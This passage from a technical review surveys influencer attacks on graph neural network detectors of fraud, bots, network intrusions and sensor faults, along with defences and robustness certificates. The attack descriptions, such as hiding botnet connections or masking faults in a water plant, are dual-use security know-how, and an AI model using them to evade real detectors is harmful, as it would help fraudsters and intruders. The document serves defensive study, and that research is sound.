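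The choice of attacker node mattered, as it did in the single-node attacks on citation graphs. On the air-quality data, BETA reduced GDN's accuracy to 30% by changing the readings of five sensors. Accuracy was 61% when the researchers chose the sensors by Nettack's method instead, and 39% when they kept BETA's sensors but used Nettack's method to change the readings.

### Hidden faults or false alarms

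Hiding a fault in a water plant could be dangerous, while a false alarm mainly wastes the operators' time. The paper's measures combine these two kinds of error. On SWaT, about 12% of the test data is anomalous. If the same share of the target's readings is anomalous, a detector that missed every anomaly but raised no false alarms would be right 88% of the time. GDN was right only 43% of the time under BETA, so it must have raised false alarms in at least 45% of all time steps.

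Operators would quickly notice a sensor that raised an alarm almost half the time. They might start to ignore it, which could help an adversary, or they might investigate. An adversary who wanted to hide a fault would alter the readings only while the fault lasted. Assessing that attack would require the share of real anomalies that BETA hid, which neither the F1 score nor the accuracy measures.

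### Intercepting the other sensors' readings

BETA uses the current readings of every sensor, including those the adversary has not compromised. Xaviar and Ardakanian assume that the adversary can intercept messages between the sensors and the central computer. The compromised sensors delay their own messages slightly, which gives the adversary time to read the other sensors' messages and calculate the changes.

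This assumption is hard to reconcile with a guarded target unless the adversary can read messages but not alter them, for example because the network authenticates messages without encrypting them. An adversary who could also alter intercepted messages could change the target's readings in transit and would not need an influencer attack. Encryption would limit the adversary to the readings of the compromised sensors, and the paper doesn't test how well BETA works with those alone.

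The adversary also needs to know which sensors the detector treats as related. Xaviar and Ardakanian argue that operators may publish this information or the adversary could infer it from past readings. But GDN learns its edges during training, so they may not match the plant's published layout.

All sensors except the target are equally easy to compromise in these tests. Xaviar and Ardakanian acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that BETA may be less effective if the attacker cannot compromise some of the most influential sensors. A plant that protects its most important sensor may well protect the closely related ones too.

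### Compromised computers

Intrusion detectors look for malicious traffic in a company's network. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) tests one called E-GraphSAGE. In its graph, the nodes are network endpoints, such as a computer's address and port, and the edges are the connections between them. It classifies edges instead of nodes.

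The adversary has taken over a computer inside the network and wants to hide its malicious connections. They know that the company uses a GNN but can't see its training data, weights or predictions, or directly edit the features it receives. They can only create more traffic, in one of three ways:

- harmless connections from the compromised computer to random others
- malicious connections from the compromised computer to random others
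- harmless connections from endpoints that are new to the network.

The first two resemble direct attacks, because each connection the adversary wants to hide has a compromised computer at one end. The study therefore provides little evidence about changing predictions for computers that the adversary does not control. But its adversary, who knows little and makes only changes that a compromised computer could make, is more realistic than most.

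Adding harmless connections from the compromised computer was usually the most effective attack. The largest effect was on the detection of Menti, one of five botnets (groups of infected computers under common control) tested. Without an attack, the detector found all of Menti's malicious connections. Across attacks that added 1 to 20 connections, it found an average of only 2.7%, so it must have found less than 14% even after a single addition.

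One connection can matter so much because most endpoints have few. In the Menti training data, the average endpoint has between three and four connections, so one harmless connection makes up a large part of the detector's information about that endpoint.

Adding malicious connections sometimes backfired, because large numbers of them formed a pattern the detector recognised. New endpoints had little effect until the adversary added more than 100, whereas a single new bot was often enough to hide another bot on Twitter. In the Twitter attack, the adversary designed each new bot for a specific target, while the new endpoints here only produced harmless traffic.

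Galli and colleagues also trained the detector on graphs with harmless connections added between endpoints that had few. This raised the average detection rate for Menti under attack from 2.7% to 92.6% without reducing overall performance on clean data.

### Public data and working detectors

Public datasets differ from the data that companies use, partly in the quality of their labels. In the survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) explain that researchers often can't tell whether an account is fake, so they rely on rough assumptions. One study treated every account that was later deleted as fake and the rest as real. But people close real accounts for many reasons, and convincing fake accounts can survive for years. When a label is wrong, an attack that appears to shield a fraudster may only have changed the prediction for an honest user.

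Public graphs are also often incomplete. Researchers tend to collect labelled accounts from different parts of a network, so many of the links around them are missing. The missing links could exaggerate the effect of an attack, because a planted account has more influence on a target with few neighbours.

Platforms also have information that the public datasets lack. YelpChi describes each review with 32 features, whereas the Facebook detector Deep Entity Classification uses more than 20,000 per account. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe detectors that check new accounts during registration, for example by looking for many accounts from the same internet address. Others check how many of an account's friend requests people accept. Such checks could remove planted accounts before a GNN uses them to classify other accounts.

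LifeIns is probably the closest of these datasets to a working system. It contains an insurer's own claims, only 1% of which are fraudulent, and the company's experts defined the relationships between claims. MonTi was also least effective overall against fraud detectors on this dataset. However, Choi and colleagues tested only one insurer's data and treated all relationships as the same type, although some fraud detectors can use several types separately.

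### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All the attacks in these studies are simulations on stored data or testbed recordings. Xu and colleagues write that attacks with fake accounts "happen every day", but they give no example of one account changing a detector's prediction for another.

Fake accounts are common. According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, Facebook removed 1.3 billion of them in 2021, Instagram 95 million and Twitter 20 million. Some people who run fake accounts try to avoid detection by connecting them to as many real users as possible, while others avoid links between their own fake accounts. Both tactics change the links of the accounts they want to hide, which is closer to a direct attack.

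Bahi notes that adversaries in fraud and security are real and adapt to defences, but may not be able to change edges as freely as many published attacks assume. The simulations show that several kinds of detector are vulnerable to influencer attacks under the stated conditions. They do not show how often fraudsters meet those conditions, or whether anyone has used such an attack against a deployed system.

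## Defences and how they hold up

To stop a change at an attacker node from affecting the target, a developer can drop suspicious edges, limit any one neighbour's influence, train the model on attacked examples, or find and remove the manipulated nodes.

### Guarding the target or ignoring the graph

The simplest precaution is to stop anyone from editing the target. This blocks direct attacks but not attacks through other nodes. In the four-account chain from earlier, 64% of the total influence on t comes from the other three accounts. The adversary needs one feature flip to mislead the model, whether at t or at its neighbour b, so freezing t's profile does not make the attack any harder.

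A model that ignores the graph is immune to influencer attacks as long as its weights stay fixed, but it loses the accuracy the graph provides. Kipf and Welling's network without citations scored 55.1% on Cora, below the 61.2% a GCN scored when Finkelshtein and colleagues attacked every test paper through its least connected neighbour. The adversary would have to attack about 65% of the papers on CiteSeer, and about 57% on PubMed, before ignoring the graph gave higher overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy matters less to a payment company if the attacked accounts are the ones it wants to catch.

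In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) use a model without the graph as a baseline when they measure attacks on overall accuracy. If a defended GNN becomes less accurate than this baseline, discarding the graph would be the better defence.

Giving neighbours less weight is a compromise, but it can backfire when a fraudulent account's own features look honest. Suppose those features favour "honest" by 0.2 and the account's neighbours favour "fraudulent" by 0.5, for a margin of 0.3. Halving the neighbours' weight halves an attacker's influence but cuts the margin from 0.3 to 0.05, so the account becomes easier to pass off as honest.

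### Dropping suspicious edges

Early attacks mostly added edges between dissimilar nodes, so several defences try to detect such edges. Before training, Jaccard-GCN divides the number of words that two linked papers share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold.

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, repeat the comparison in every layer, using the nodes' current representations. GNNGuard first calculates the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between node u and each neighbour v, which is high when their representations point in similar directions. It then gives neighbour v the weight

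$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{k} s_{uk}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1},$$

where k runs over u's neighbours and n is the number of neighbours with a similarity other than zero. The node's own representation gets the weight 1/(n + 1). Suppose an account has two partners with similarity 0.6 and an attacker node has just linked to it with similarity 0.1. The partners each get a weight of 0.35, the account itself gets 0.25 and the attacker gets 0.06. A plain average would give all four 0.25.

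GNNGuard also removes some edges. A small learned function takes an edge's weights in both directions, and GNNGuard drops the edge if the output is below a threshold. It then mixes each edge's new weight with its weight from the previous layer, because sudden changes between layers can make training unstable.

Zhang and Zitnik tested influencer attacks separately from direct ones. For each target, they used Nettack to change the edges of five neighbours, then trained the model on the altered graph. The table shows accuracy for GIN, a GNN that sums neighbours' representations instead of averaging them.

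| Graph | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, Jaccard filter | Attack, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1% | 52.5% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| CiteSeer | 72.5% | 48.0% | 67.5% | 84.5% |
| ogbn-arxiv, computer science papers | 66.1% | 57.0% | 60.5% | 71.0% |
| Disease Pathway, interacting proteins | 71.9% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 69.5% |

On CiteSeer, the defended model under attack appears to do better than the undefended model without an attack, probably because the columns describe different nodes. The first column seems to cover the whole test set, while the attacks used 40 targets that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy on these targets started near 100%. GNNGuard still left more than a fifth of the Cora targets misclassified, but this was a large improvement on no defence. In their appendices, Zhang and Zitnik report an average gain of 22.6% (apparently percentage points)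 against influencer attacks across five GNNs and four graphs.

A filter of this kind has to check edges throughout the target's neighbourhood, because an influencer attack may alter only a neighbour's links. It will also remove some genuine edges, but Finkelshtein and colleagues' test with blanked-out features suggests that losing one neighbour usually does little harm.

Feature similarity is a poor test of whether an edge is genuine when fraudsters deal mostly with their victims, because genuine edges then join unlike accounts. For such graphs, Zhang and Zitnik compare the patterns of links around nodes instead of the nodes' features. This raised a GCN's accuracy under direct attack from 38.5% to 71.5% on an artificial graph whose labels depended only on those patterns. Labels in a payment network would not follow link patterns as closely.

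### Limiting the effect of one neighbour

A single extreme value can move an average a long way but has little effect on a median. Robust aggregation applies this idea to the way a GNN combines neighbours. One version, the Soft Medoid, gives node i's representation $h_i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{j} \|h_i - h_j\|\right),$$

where j runs over the nodes being combined and T controls how sharply the weight falls with distance. Suppose four representations are the single numbers 1, 2, 3 and 30, and T is 10. The average is 9, but the Soft Medoid gives about 2.1, because 30 is far from all the others. The protection depends on the attackers being a minority. If three of the four values came from attackers, the genuine value would be the outlier.

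Finkelshtein and colleagues tested their single-node feature attack on this defence and on two that change the training. One trains a GCN for robustness with Zügner and Günnemann's method. The other, LAT-GCN, perturbs the model's hidden representations during training. The table shows accuracy when the attacker node is either a random node within reach of the target or the target's neighbour with the fewest neighbours.

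| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, random attacker | Cora, chosen neighbour | CiteSeer, no attack | CiteSeer, random attacker | CiteSeer, chosen neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 80.5% | 71.5% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 47.7% | 34.5% |
| Soft Medoid GCN | 78.8% | 48.8% | 38.7% | 68.2% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Robustly trained GCN | 79.7% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 29.5% |
| LAT-GCN | 80.1% | 62.2% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 35.2% | 27.0% |

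Finkelshtein and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that robust models are as vulnerable as a standard GCN. The Soft Medoid made the model much more vulnerable. On Cora, one random attacker node lowered its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 9 for the plain GCN. Robust training helped by 3 to 5 points on Cora, but on CiteSeer it lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

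The paper does not explain why the Soft Medoid did so badly. One possible reason is that it gives the most weight to the most central neighbour. An attacker would then gain influence if its new features put it in the middle of the group, and changing a few words would not necessarily make it an outlier.

### Training on attacked examples

Finkelshtein and colleagues tried adversarial training with their own attack. At each training step, they altered one attacker node for every labelled node, then gave equal weight to the model's errors on the original and altered versions.

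On PubMed, adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training. Accuracy without an attack fell from 78.5% to 76.0%. With a random attacker node, the adversarially trained model scored 73.5% and the ordinary one 74.3%. When the attacker node was chosen instead, the scores fell to 64.8% and 66.0%. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that the model became robust only around the labelled nodes, of which PubMed has just 60.

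Training on altered graphs can work when the alterations resemble those in the test. Added harmless connections had misled Galli and colleagues' botnet detector, but it recovered almost completely after they trained it on graphs with the same kind of additions.

Mafi and colleagues propose a cheaper method called SepAT. Adversarial training is usually slow because the developer has to search for a new attack at every step. SepAT instead uses their formula for the strongest feature attack on a linear GCN, which moves every node's features in the same direction $w_1$ and those of hubs the furthest. If Δ is this change, SepAT adds the following penalty to the training objective:

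$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|} \sum_{u \in V_L} \left( \|f(X+\Delta)_u - f(X)_u\|^2 + \|f(X-\Delta)_u - f(X)_u\|^2 \right).$$

Here $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $f(X)_u$ is the model's output for node u, and α sets the strength of the penalty. SepAT tries both Δ and −Δ because the ReLU can respond differently to them. Shrinking the model's weights would not help, since the classification margins would shrink in the same proportion as the attack's effect.

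| Graph | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, SepAT | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

On Cora, SepAT greatly improved accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by only half a point. On PubMed, it gained 2 points under attack but lost 2.2 without one. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to PubMed's continuous features, for which the direction $w_1$ accounts for only about a quarter of the attack's damage.

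The test attack altered every node, so it was not an influencer attack. It also used the same formula as the training. An adversary with one target would choose a different direction, the one that best separates the target's correct class from the runner-up. SepAT protects against that attack only to the extent that this direction overlaps with the one used in training. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SepAT against adversaries who adapt by choosing other directions.

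### Detecting manipulated accounts

A company could also look for the attacker nodes themselves. *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) presents CB-RBM, a detector that checks whether an account's features fit those of its neighbours. Accounts that deal with each other tend to have related features, but a newly planted account has no history of such dealings. CB-RBM needs no examples of fraud because it learns from accounts that nobody has reported for some time.

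The detector first averages the features of an account's neighbours. If neighbours usually differ on a certain feature, it reverses that feature's sign. It then uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model whose hidden units respond to patterns in the data, to calculate how much the neighbours' average improves the account's fit to the learned patterns:

$$CB = \sum_{j} \left[\ln\left(1 + e^{a_j + g_j}\right) - \ln\left(1 + e^{a_j}\right)\right].$$

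For hidden unit j, $a_j$ is the input from the account's own features and $g_j$ is the input from its neighbours. A learned gate keeps $g_j$ small when the neighbourhood looks unfamiliar. When $a_j = 1$, a unit contributes 1.74 to the score if $g_j = 2$ and nothing if $g_j = 0$. The detector flags accounts that score below a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of genuine accounts are flagged.

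Bayram and Cordy tested the detector on about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, some used for phishing, and 11,000 Reddit users, some of them banned. The median genuine wallet scored 1,046, and a planted one scored 28. Of the four main attacks, the hardest to detect linked the adversary's account to the ten genuine accounts with the most connections. The detector still caught 97% of the adversary's accounts on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit in this attack.

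Hijacked accounts are different because they have genuine neighbours. The test closest to this case combined features from fraudulent accounts with genuine neighbourhoods. The table shows the share of accounts the detector flagged, multiplied by the share of genuine accounts it left unflagged after the data had gradually changed.

| Account's features | Neighbourhood | Ethereum | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
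| Fraudulent | Random | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Genuine | Random | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Fraudulent | Genuine | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Genuine | Genuine | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On Ethereum, a genuine neighbourhood hid fraudulent features from the detector almost completely. On Reddit, the detector still caught many such accounts, perhaps because the Reddit features reveal more about each user. Even the Reddit result probably overstates the chance of catching an influencer attack, in which a hijacker may change only a few of the account's features.

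Results for real offenders with established connections also suggest caution. The detector ranked a random phishing wallet as more suspicious than a random genuine one 84% of the time, but for banned Reddit users it managed the equivalent only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. A check for sudden changes in an account's behaviour would probably work better against hijacking, since the company can compare the account's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

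Planted accounts can also evade detection if the adversary knows the detector's weights. When Bayram and Cordy let such an adversary adjust both an account's features and its neighbourhood average, the Reddit detector soon ranked fraudulent accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones. The detector can also flag honest newcomers who have few connections, so Bayram and Cordy recommend using its score to choose cases for human review rather than to block accounts automatically.

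### Attacks designed for the defence

Nettack selects its changes using an undefended GCN, so a test with Nettack shows how well a defence works against an attacker who does not know about it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In the NeurIPS reviews of *GNNGuard* (2020), one reviewer called the lack of a test with an adaptive attack the paper's main weakness.

Adapting to a defence can be easy for an adversary who controls a node's features as well as its edges. Suppose a filter deletes edges between papers that have no words in common. An attacker paper and a target each contain 19 words and share none, so the filter would delete a new edge between them. With one extra change, adding one of the target's words to the attacker paper, the adversary raises their Jaccard similarity from 0 to 1/38, and the filter keeps the edge.

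Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences against edge changes and chose seven to attack. The seven included Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and the Soft Median, a relative of the Soft Medoid. Their adversary knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. Where part of a defence made it hard to calculate which edges mattered, the researchers planned the attack with that part removed or replaced by a smoother approximation, then tested the planned changes on the complete defence.

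A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, while one on SVD-GCN took about three days. SVD-GCN keeps only the broadest patterns in the adjacency matrix, which filters out many of the edges that Nettack adds. The adaptive attack therefore favours edges that fit the existing patterns, often links to nodes that already have many links. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

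Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40% on average, compared with attacks planned on an undefended GCN. Robustness here combines accuracy over a range of attack budgets. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN with tuned settings, and most of the others made little difference. The Soft Median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported.

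An attacker may not need to know which defence a company uses. Changes designed to defeat one of the seven defences, ProGNN, also worked well against several others. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that developers can use them as a first test. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

These experiments let the adversary change any edge, including the target's own, so they do not measure influencer attacks. The defences might hold up better against somebody who controls only a few other accounts. The most effective attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median also relied unusually heavily on deleting edges, which a hijacker cannot do in a payment network. But the main experiments changed only edges, and the single-node attack on the Soft Medoid shows that a model built to resist edge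 changes can fail badly when one neighbour's features change.

In November 2026, *GPromptShield* argued that most existing defences are weak because they rely on a fixed property, such as the similarity of linked nodes, which an attacker can preserve during the attack. In its alternative, the developer generates many harmful edges and trains a detector to recognise them. This avoids choosing one property in advance, but the detector could still miss edges unlike those in its training data.

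## Guarantees against a limited number of attacker nodes

Adaptive attacks weakened most of the defences that researchers had tested only against known attacks. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that the model gives the target the same class in every altered graph within a stated limit, whatever attack produced it. For an influencer attack, the most useful limit is the number of attacker nodes.

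A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model classifies a fraudulent account as honest, a certificate might prove that no three other accounts could change that classification. Researchers therefore distinguish the certified ratio, the share of predictions proven stable, from the certified accuracy, the share both proven stable and correct. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because the proofs usually assume a stronger adversary than any real one. Bahi notes that certificates cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

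### From changed words to controlled accounts

Earlier certificates for GNNs assumed a limit on the number of individual features the adversary could change. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) tested one such certificate on CiteSeer in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, and it tolerated an average of about 7 deleted words in the whole graph. The average CiteSeer paper contains about 33 words, so this guarantee would not cover an adversary who erased the text of one typical paper.

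In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) point out that the mismatch between guarantees about single features and guarantees about whole nodes grows with the number of features. They convert the first kind into the second by dividing the number of tolerated feature changes by the number of features per node. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 features, so a certificate would have to tolerate 1,433 changes to cover an adversary who fully controls one paper. Their own method covers an adversary who rewrites every feature of up to ρ nodes, regardless of the number of features, but it requires all edges to stay the same.

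### Intercepting messages at random

The method makes a few thousand random copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and blanks each node with probability $p_a$. Blanking replaces all of a node's features with a fixed vector learned during training. An ordinary GNN classifies the target in each copy, and the "smoothed" model outputs the class the GNN predicts most often.

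An attacker node can affect the target in a given copy only if the method has not blanked it and an unbroken route of edges still leads to the target. Let D be the probability that at least one attacker node meets both conditions. In the other copies, the attack does not change anything that the GNN uses to classify the target, so the answer stays the same. Scholten and colleagues assume that the adversary fully controls the answer whenever a message arrives. The top class can then lose at most a share D of the votes, and the second class can gain at most D. If their original shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the prediction is safe when

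$$p_1 - p_2 > 2D.$$

For a single attacker node w, other than the target, the probability is at most

$$D_w = \left[1 - \prod_{q}\left(1 - (1 - p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right](1 - p_a),$$

where q runs over the routes from w to the target that visit no node twice and are no longer than the number of layers. The length of route q is |q|. A target needs no edge to use its own features, so its probability is simply $1 - p_a$.

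In one of the paper's main experiments, $p_d$ is 0.31 and $p_a$ is 0.794. The probability D is then 0.206 for the target itself, 0.69 × 0.206 ≈ 0.142 for a neighbour with a single route to the target, and 0.69² × 0.206 ≈ 0.098 for a node two steps away on a single path. Extra routes increase D. In a two-layer model, it rises from 0.142 to 0.173 for a neighbour that also shares another neighbour with the target.

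For several attackers, the adversary would choose the nodes whose messages are most likely to arrive. Scholten and colleagues take the ρ largest single-node probabilities and combine them:

$$D \leq 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1 - D_i).$$

| Attacker nodes | D if all are neighbours | D if all are two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.403 |
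| 6 | 0.601 | 0.462 |
| 7 | 0.658 | 0.515 |

Even if every copy gives the same answer, D must stay below 0.5, so the guarantee can cover at most four such neighbours or six such distant nodes. With a vote of 80% to 10%, D must stay below 0.35, which allows only two neighbours or four distant nodes.

These limits do not depend on how much weight the GNN gives to a message, so the certificate is valid for any GNN that passes messages along edges. However, it can greatly underestimate how many hubs could attack without changing the prediction. The small partner in the earlier example had about 20 times as much influence on the target as the busy shop, but here both have a D of 0.142 if each has a single route.

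The formula for several attackers also treats all routes as independent. If several attackers can reach the target only through the same partner, the method blocks them all whenever it deletes the edge from that partner to the target. An exact calculation then extends the guarantee from six attackers to eight. Scholten and colleagues can make such calculations when the target's surroundings form a tree, which is the case for 25% of the papers in Cora-ML. They found that the gain was usually small, because a worst-case adversary spreads the attackers over different branches.

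### The price in accuracy

Tolerating more attackers requires intercepting more messages, including genuine ones. With blanking alone, a guarantee against ten attackers needs a $p_a$ above 0.933, so the model has to work with fewer than 7% of the nodes' features at a time.

With the rates of 0.31 and 0.794, a smoothed graph attention network still classified 79% of Cora-ML's test papers correctly. But this model had an extra connection that always gave it the target's unblanked features. Scholten and colleagues added it because blanking the target in most copies can hurt accuracy. The connection removes the guarantee for changes to the target itself, so the D of 0.206 does not apply to this model, and its certificate covers only influencer attacks.

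Among many random combinations of edge-deletion and node-blanking rates tested for attacks from two steps away, using both methods together gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, while deleting edges alone worked best on PubMed. Attention-based models did better than GCNs, possibly because random deletions disturb the GCN's weighting by degree. Blanking fewer nodes during training than during testing also helped. The results were worse on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers in 40 classes, where a smoothed GCN reached only 53% accuracy.

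Removing some edges permanently can strengthen the guarantee because it leaves fewer routes to intercept. Scholten and colleagues preprocessed Cora-ML to reduce the number of edges, counted once in each direction, from 15,962 to 14,606. Accuracy stayed at 80%, and the certificates against attackers two steps away became much stronger. However, the proof assumes that the adversary acts after preprocessing and cannot influence which edges are removed. A company that pruned its graph every night using current account data would not meet this condition.

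### How many samples the proof needs

Nobody can classify every possible random copy, so the vote shares are estimates. Scholten and colleagues used 1,000 copies to find the two leading classes and 3,000 more to estimate their shares, with 99% confidence. If all 3,000 copies agree, the true share of the top class is at least about 99.8%, with that confidence. If the shares of the two leading classes are too close, the model gives no answer.

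The 99% confidence applies to each prediction separately, so among 1,000 accounts, up to about ten could receive a certificate that the true vote shares do not justify. A company could reduce this risk by raising the confidence to 99.99%, which hardly weakened the certificates, even with 2,000 copies.

In one comparison on Cora-ML, 2,000 copies were enough, and the calculation took 17 seconds plus 8 seconds of preparation. More copies add little because the deletion and blanking rates already limit how many attackers the proof can cover. An earlier smoothing method used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes.

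### When an attacker adds an edge

The certificate applies to one known graph. A hijacked account six payments away from the target has a D of zero in a two-layer model, but a single payment to the target raises it to 0.142. The adversary could make such payments from many accounts, so a certificate from the day before gives no guarantee for the new graph.

The company could recalculate the certificate after the payments. It would then know whether further changes to the accounts' profiles could alter the prediction, but not whether the payments had already altered it.

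Scholten and colleagues explain that deleting edges can also give a guarantee against planted accounts if the defender knows where they link. Blanking does not help, because a new account can affect its neighbours even when its features are blank. With $p_d$ at 0.31, a message from a planted neighbour arrives with probability 0.69, which is too high for any guarantee. A guarantee against even one planted account would require deleting more than half of the edges in each copy.

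### One set of attackers, many targets

An adversary who wants to mislead a model about many accounts must use the same attacker nodes and the same altered graph for all of them. Certifying each target separately ignores this restriction. Schuchardt and colleagues use the restriction to prove how many predictions will survive a single attack.

Suppose a company has certificates for 100 accounts, each covering up to 7 changed features, and the adversary can change 40. No single certificate covers an attack of this size. But if the accounts are so far apart in the graph that no change can affect two of them, the adversary needs at least 8 separate changes to exceed each account's certificate. They can do this for at most five accounts, so at least 95 are safe.

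Real neighbourhoods overlap, so Schuchardt and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the worst way to distribute the changes. To save time, the program allows impossible attacks, such as changing half a feature. This can only make the adversary stronger, so the guarantee still holds. On CiteSeer, the average number of deleted words that the certificate covered rose from 7 to 351, and each calculation took about 0.3 seconds.

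The program can also apply the 2018 rule with a limited number of attacker nodes, which the adversary may choose. In a test on Cora-ML, the researchers limited each attacker to 16 deleted edges. Beyond a certain point, a larger total budget did no further harm, because the attackers had no permitted changes left that could exceed another certificate.

A collective certificate shows how many predictions are safe, but not which ones. It therefore adds no guarantee against an adversary with a single target, who can use the whole attack budget near that node.

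It also loses its advantage when the adversary can add edges. Any node might then become the target's neighbour, so every prediction could depend on the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues exclude new edges for this reason, and argue that additions are less relevant in practice than deletions. In payment networks, however, additions are more relevant.

### Planted accounts with unknown links

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines random interception with a collective certificate. The adversary can add up to ρ new nodes, each with any features and at most τ edges. An optimisation program searches for the edge placement that puts the most predictions at risk, so the defender does not need to know where the edges will go.

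They set τ to about the average degree, which was 6 on Cora-ML and 4 on CiteSeer, and certified groups of 100 correctly classified papers. The table shows their better collective method on CiteSeer, where each random copy omitted 90% of the edges and 80% of the nodes.

| Planted nodes | Certified when each target is considered separately | Certified as a group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
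| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

With 140 planted nodes, at least 81 of the 100 predictions would survive any permitted attack, on average. For a fraudster targeting one particular account, however, the relevant figure is 0%. The collective method does slightly worse with 20 planted nodes because the program allows fractional edges. Lai and colleagues suggest calculating both certificates, which can use the same 100,000 random copies.

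The guarantee for 20 nodes seems surprisingly strong, since all 20 could link to a paper with only three or four genuine neighbours. It is possible because the smoothed model makes little use of neighbours. A message from any one neighbour arrives in only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the copies, so a paper with four neighbours receives nothing from them in about 92% of copies. Lai and colleagues rejected settings that were less accurate than a network that doesn't use the graph, but planted nodes could not affect that network at all.

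### Dividing the graph into subgraphs

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces random copies with a fixed division of the graph, so its guarantee holds with certainty. A hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number, assigns each edge to one of T subgraphs, all of which keep every node and its features. The same GNN classifies the target in each subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting an edge changes at most one vote. If the top class leads by 100 votes, the adversary would need to change about 50 votes to overturn the result.

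In this version, a planted account with 30 edges can change up to 30 votes. The node-centric version avoids this by treating each edge as two one-way connections and putting all of a node's outgoing connections in the same subgraph. The account can then send messages in only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote about any other account, however many edges it has.

Li and Wang describe the guarantee as covering arbitrary changes to nodes, edges and features. But the target's own features are present in every subgraph, so changing them can alter every vote. For feature changes, the proof therefore holds against influencer attacks but not direct ones.

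On the node classification graphs, both versions achieved about 70% certified accuracy against 200 changes. In the node-centric version, each attacker node whose features change, each planted or deleted node, and each separately altered edge counts as one change. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly. On Cora-ML, it was 73% for an undefended GCN, 70% for the edge-based version and 68% for the node-centric version. Testing took about 7 seconds, compared with 1,658 seconds for an earlier smoothing method against planted nodes. On an Amazon graph of 2.4 million products, accuracy fell from 72% to 68% and testing time rose from about 1 second to 107 seconds.

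A guarantee against 200 changed votes requires at least 400 subgraphs, and dividing a graph this finely removes most of its usefulness. A paper with six neighbours can receive messages in at most 6 of the 400 subgraphs. In the other 394, the GNN has only the paper's own features, so it gives the same answer every time. Even if the remaining six votes all go to another class, about 194 votes must change to overturn the result. The large certified size therefore comes mainly from ignoring the neighbours. Li and Wang compare their accuracy with that of ordinary GNNs, but a network that uses no graph would be a more demanding baseline.

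### Guarantees for a retrained model

The interception method, Lai and colleagues' certificate and AGNNCert all assume the adversary acts after training. A payment company that retrains its model every night also needs a guarantee against poisoning.

In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapt the division into subgraphs by training a separate classifier on each one. Changing an edge in the training data then affects only one classifier and so at most one vote.

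Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. On Cora-ML, the subgraphs had almost no edges left once there were more than about 50 of them. The classifiers then performed like a network that does not use the graph, which edge changes cannot affect. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the guarantees against edge changes are vacuous, because the certified accuracy falls below that of such a network. They also reject the guarantee against feature changes for node classification, because every node appears in every subgraph. This objection clearly applies if the attacker node is the target or one of the labelled training nodes, because each classifier uses their features directly.

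An alternative, ST-GPA, adds artificial edges to each subgraph. It first trains a GNN on the sparse subgraph, then links nodes that the GNN confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. The second GNNs vote on the final prediction. With 800 subgraphs on Cora-ML, the combined model was more accurate than a network that doesn't use the graph. Without the added edges, it was less accurate than that network. In principle, a vote among 800 GNNs can tolerate up to 400 edge changes.

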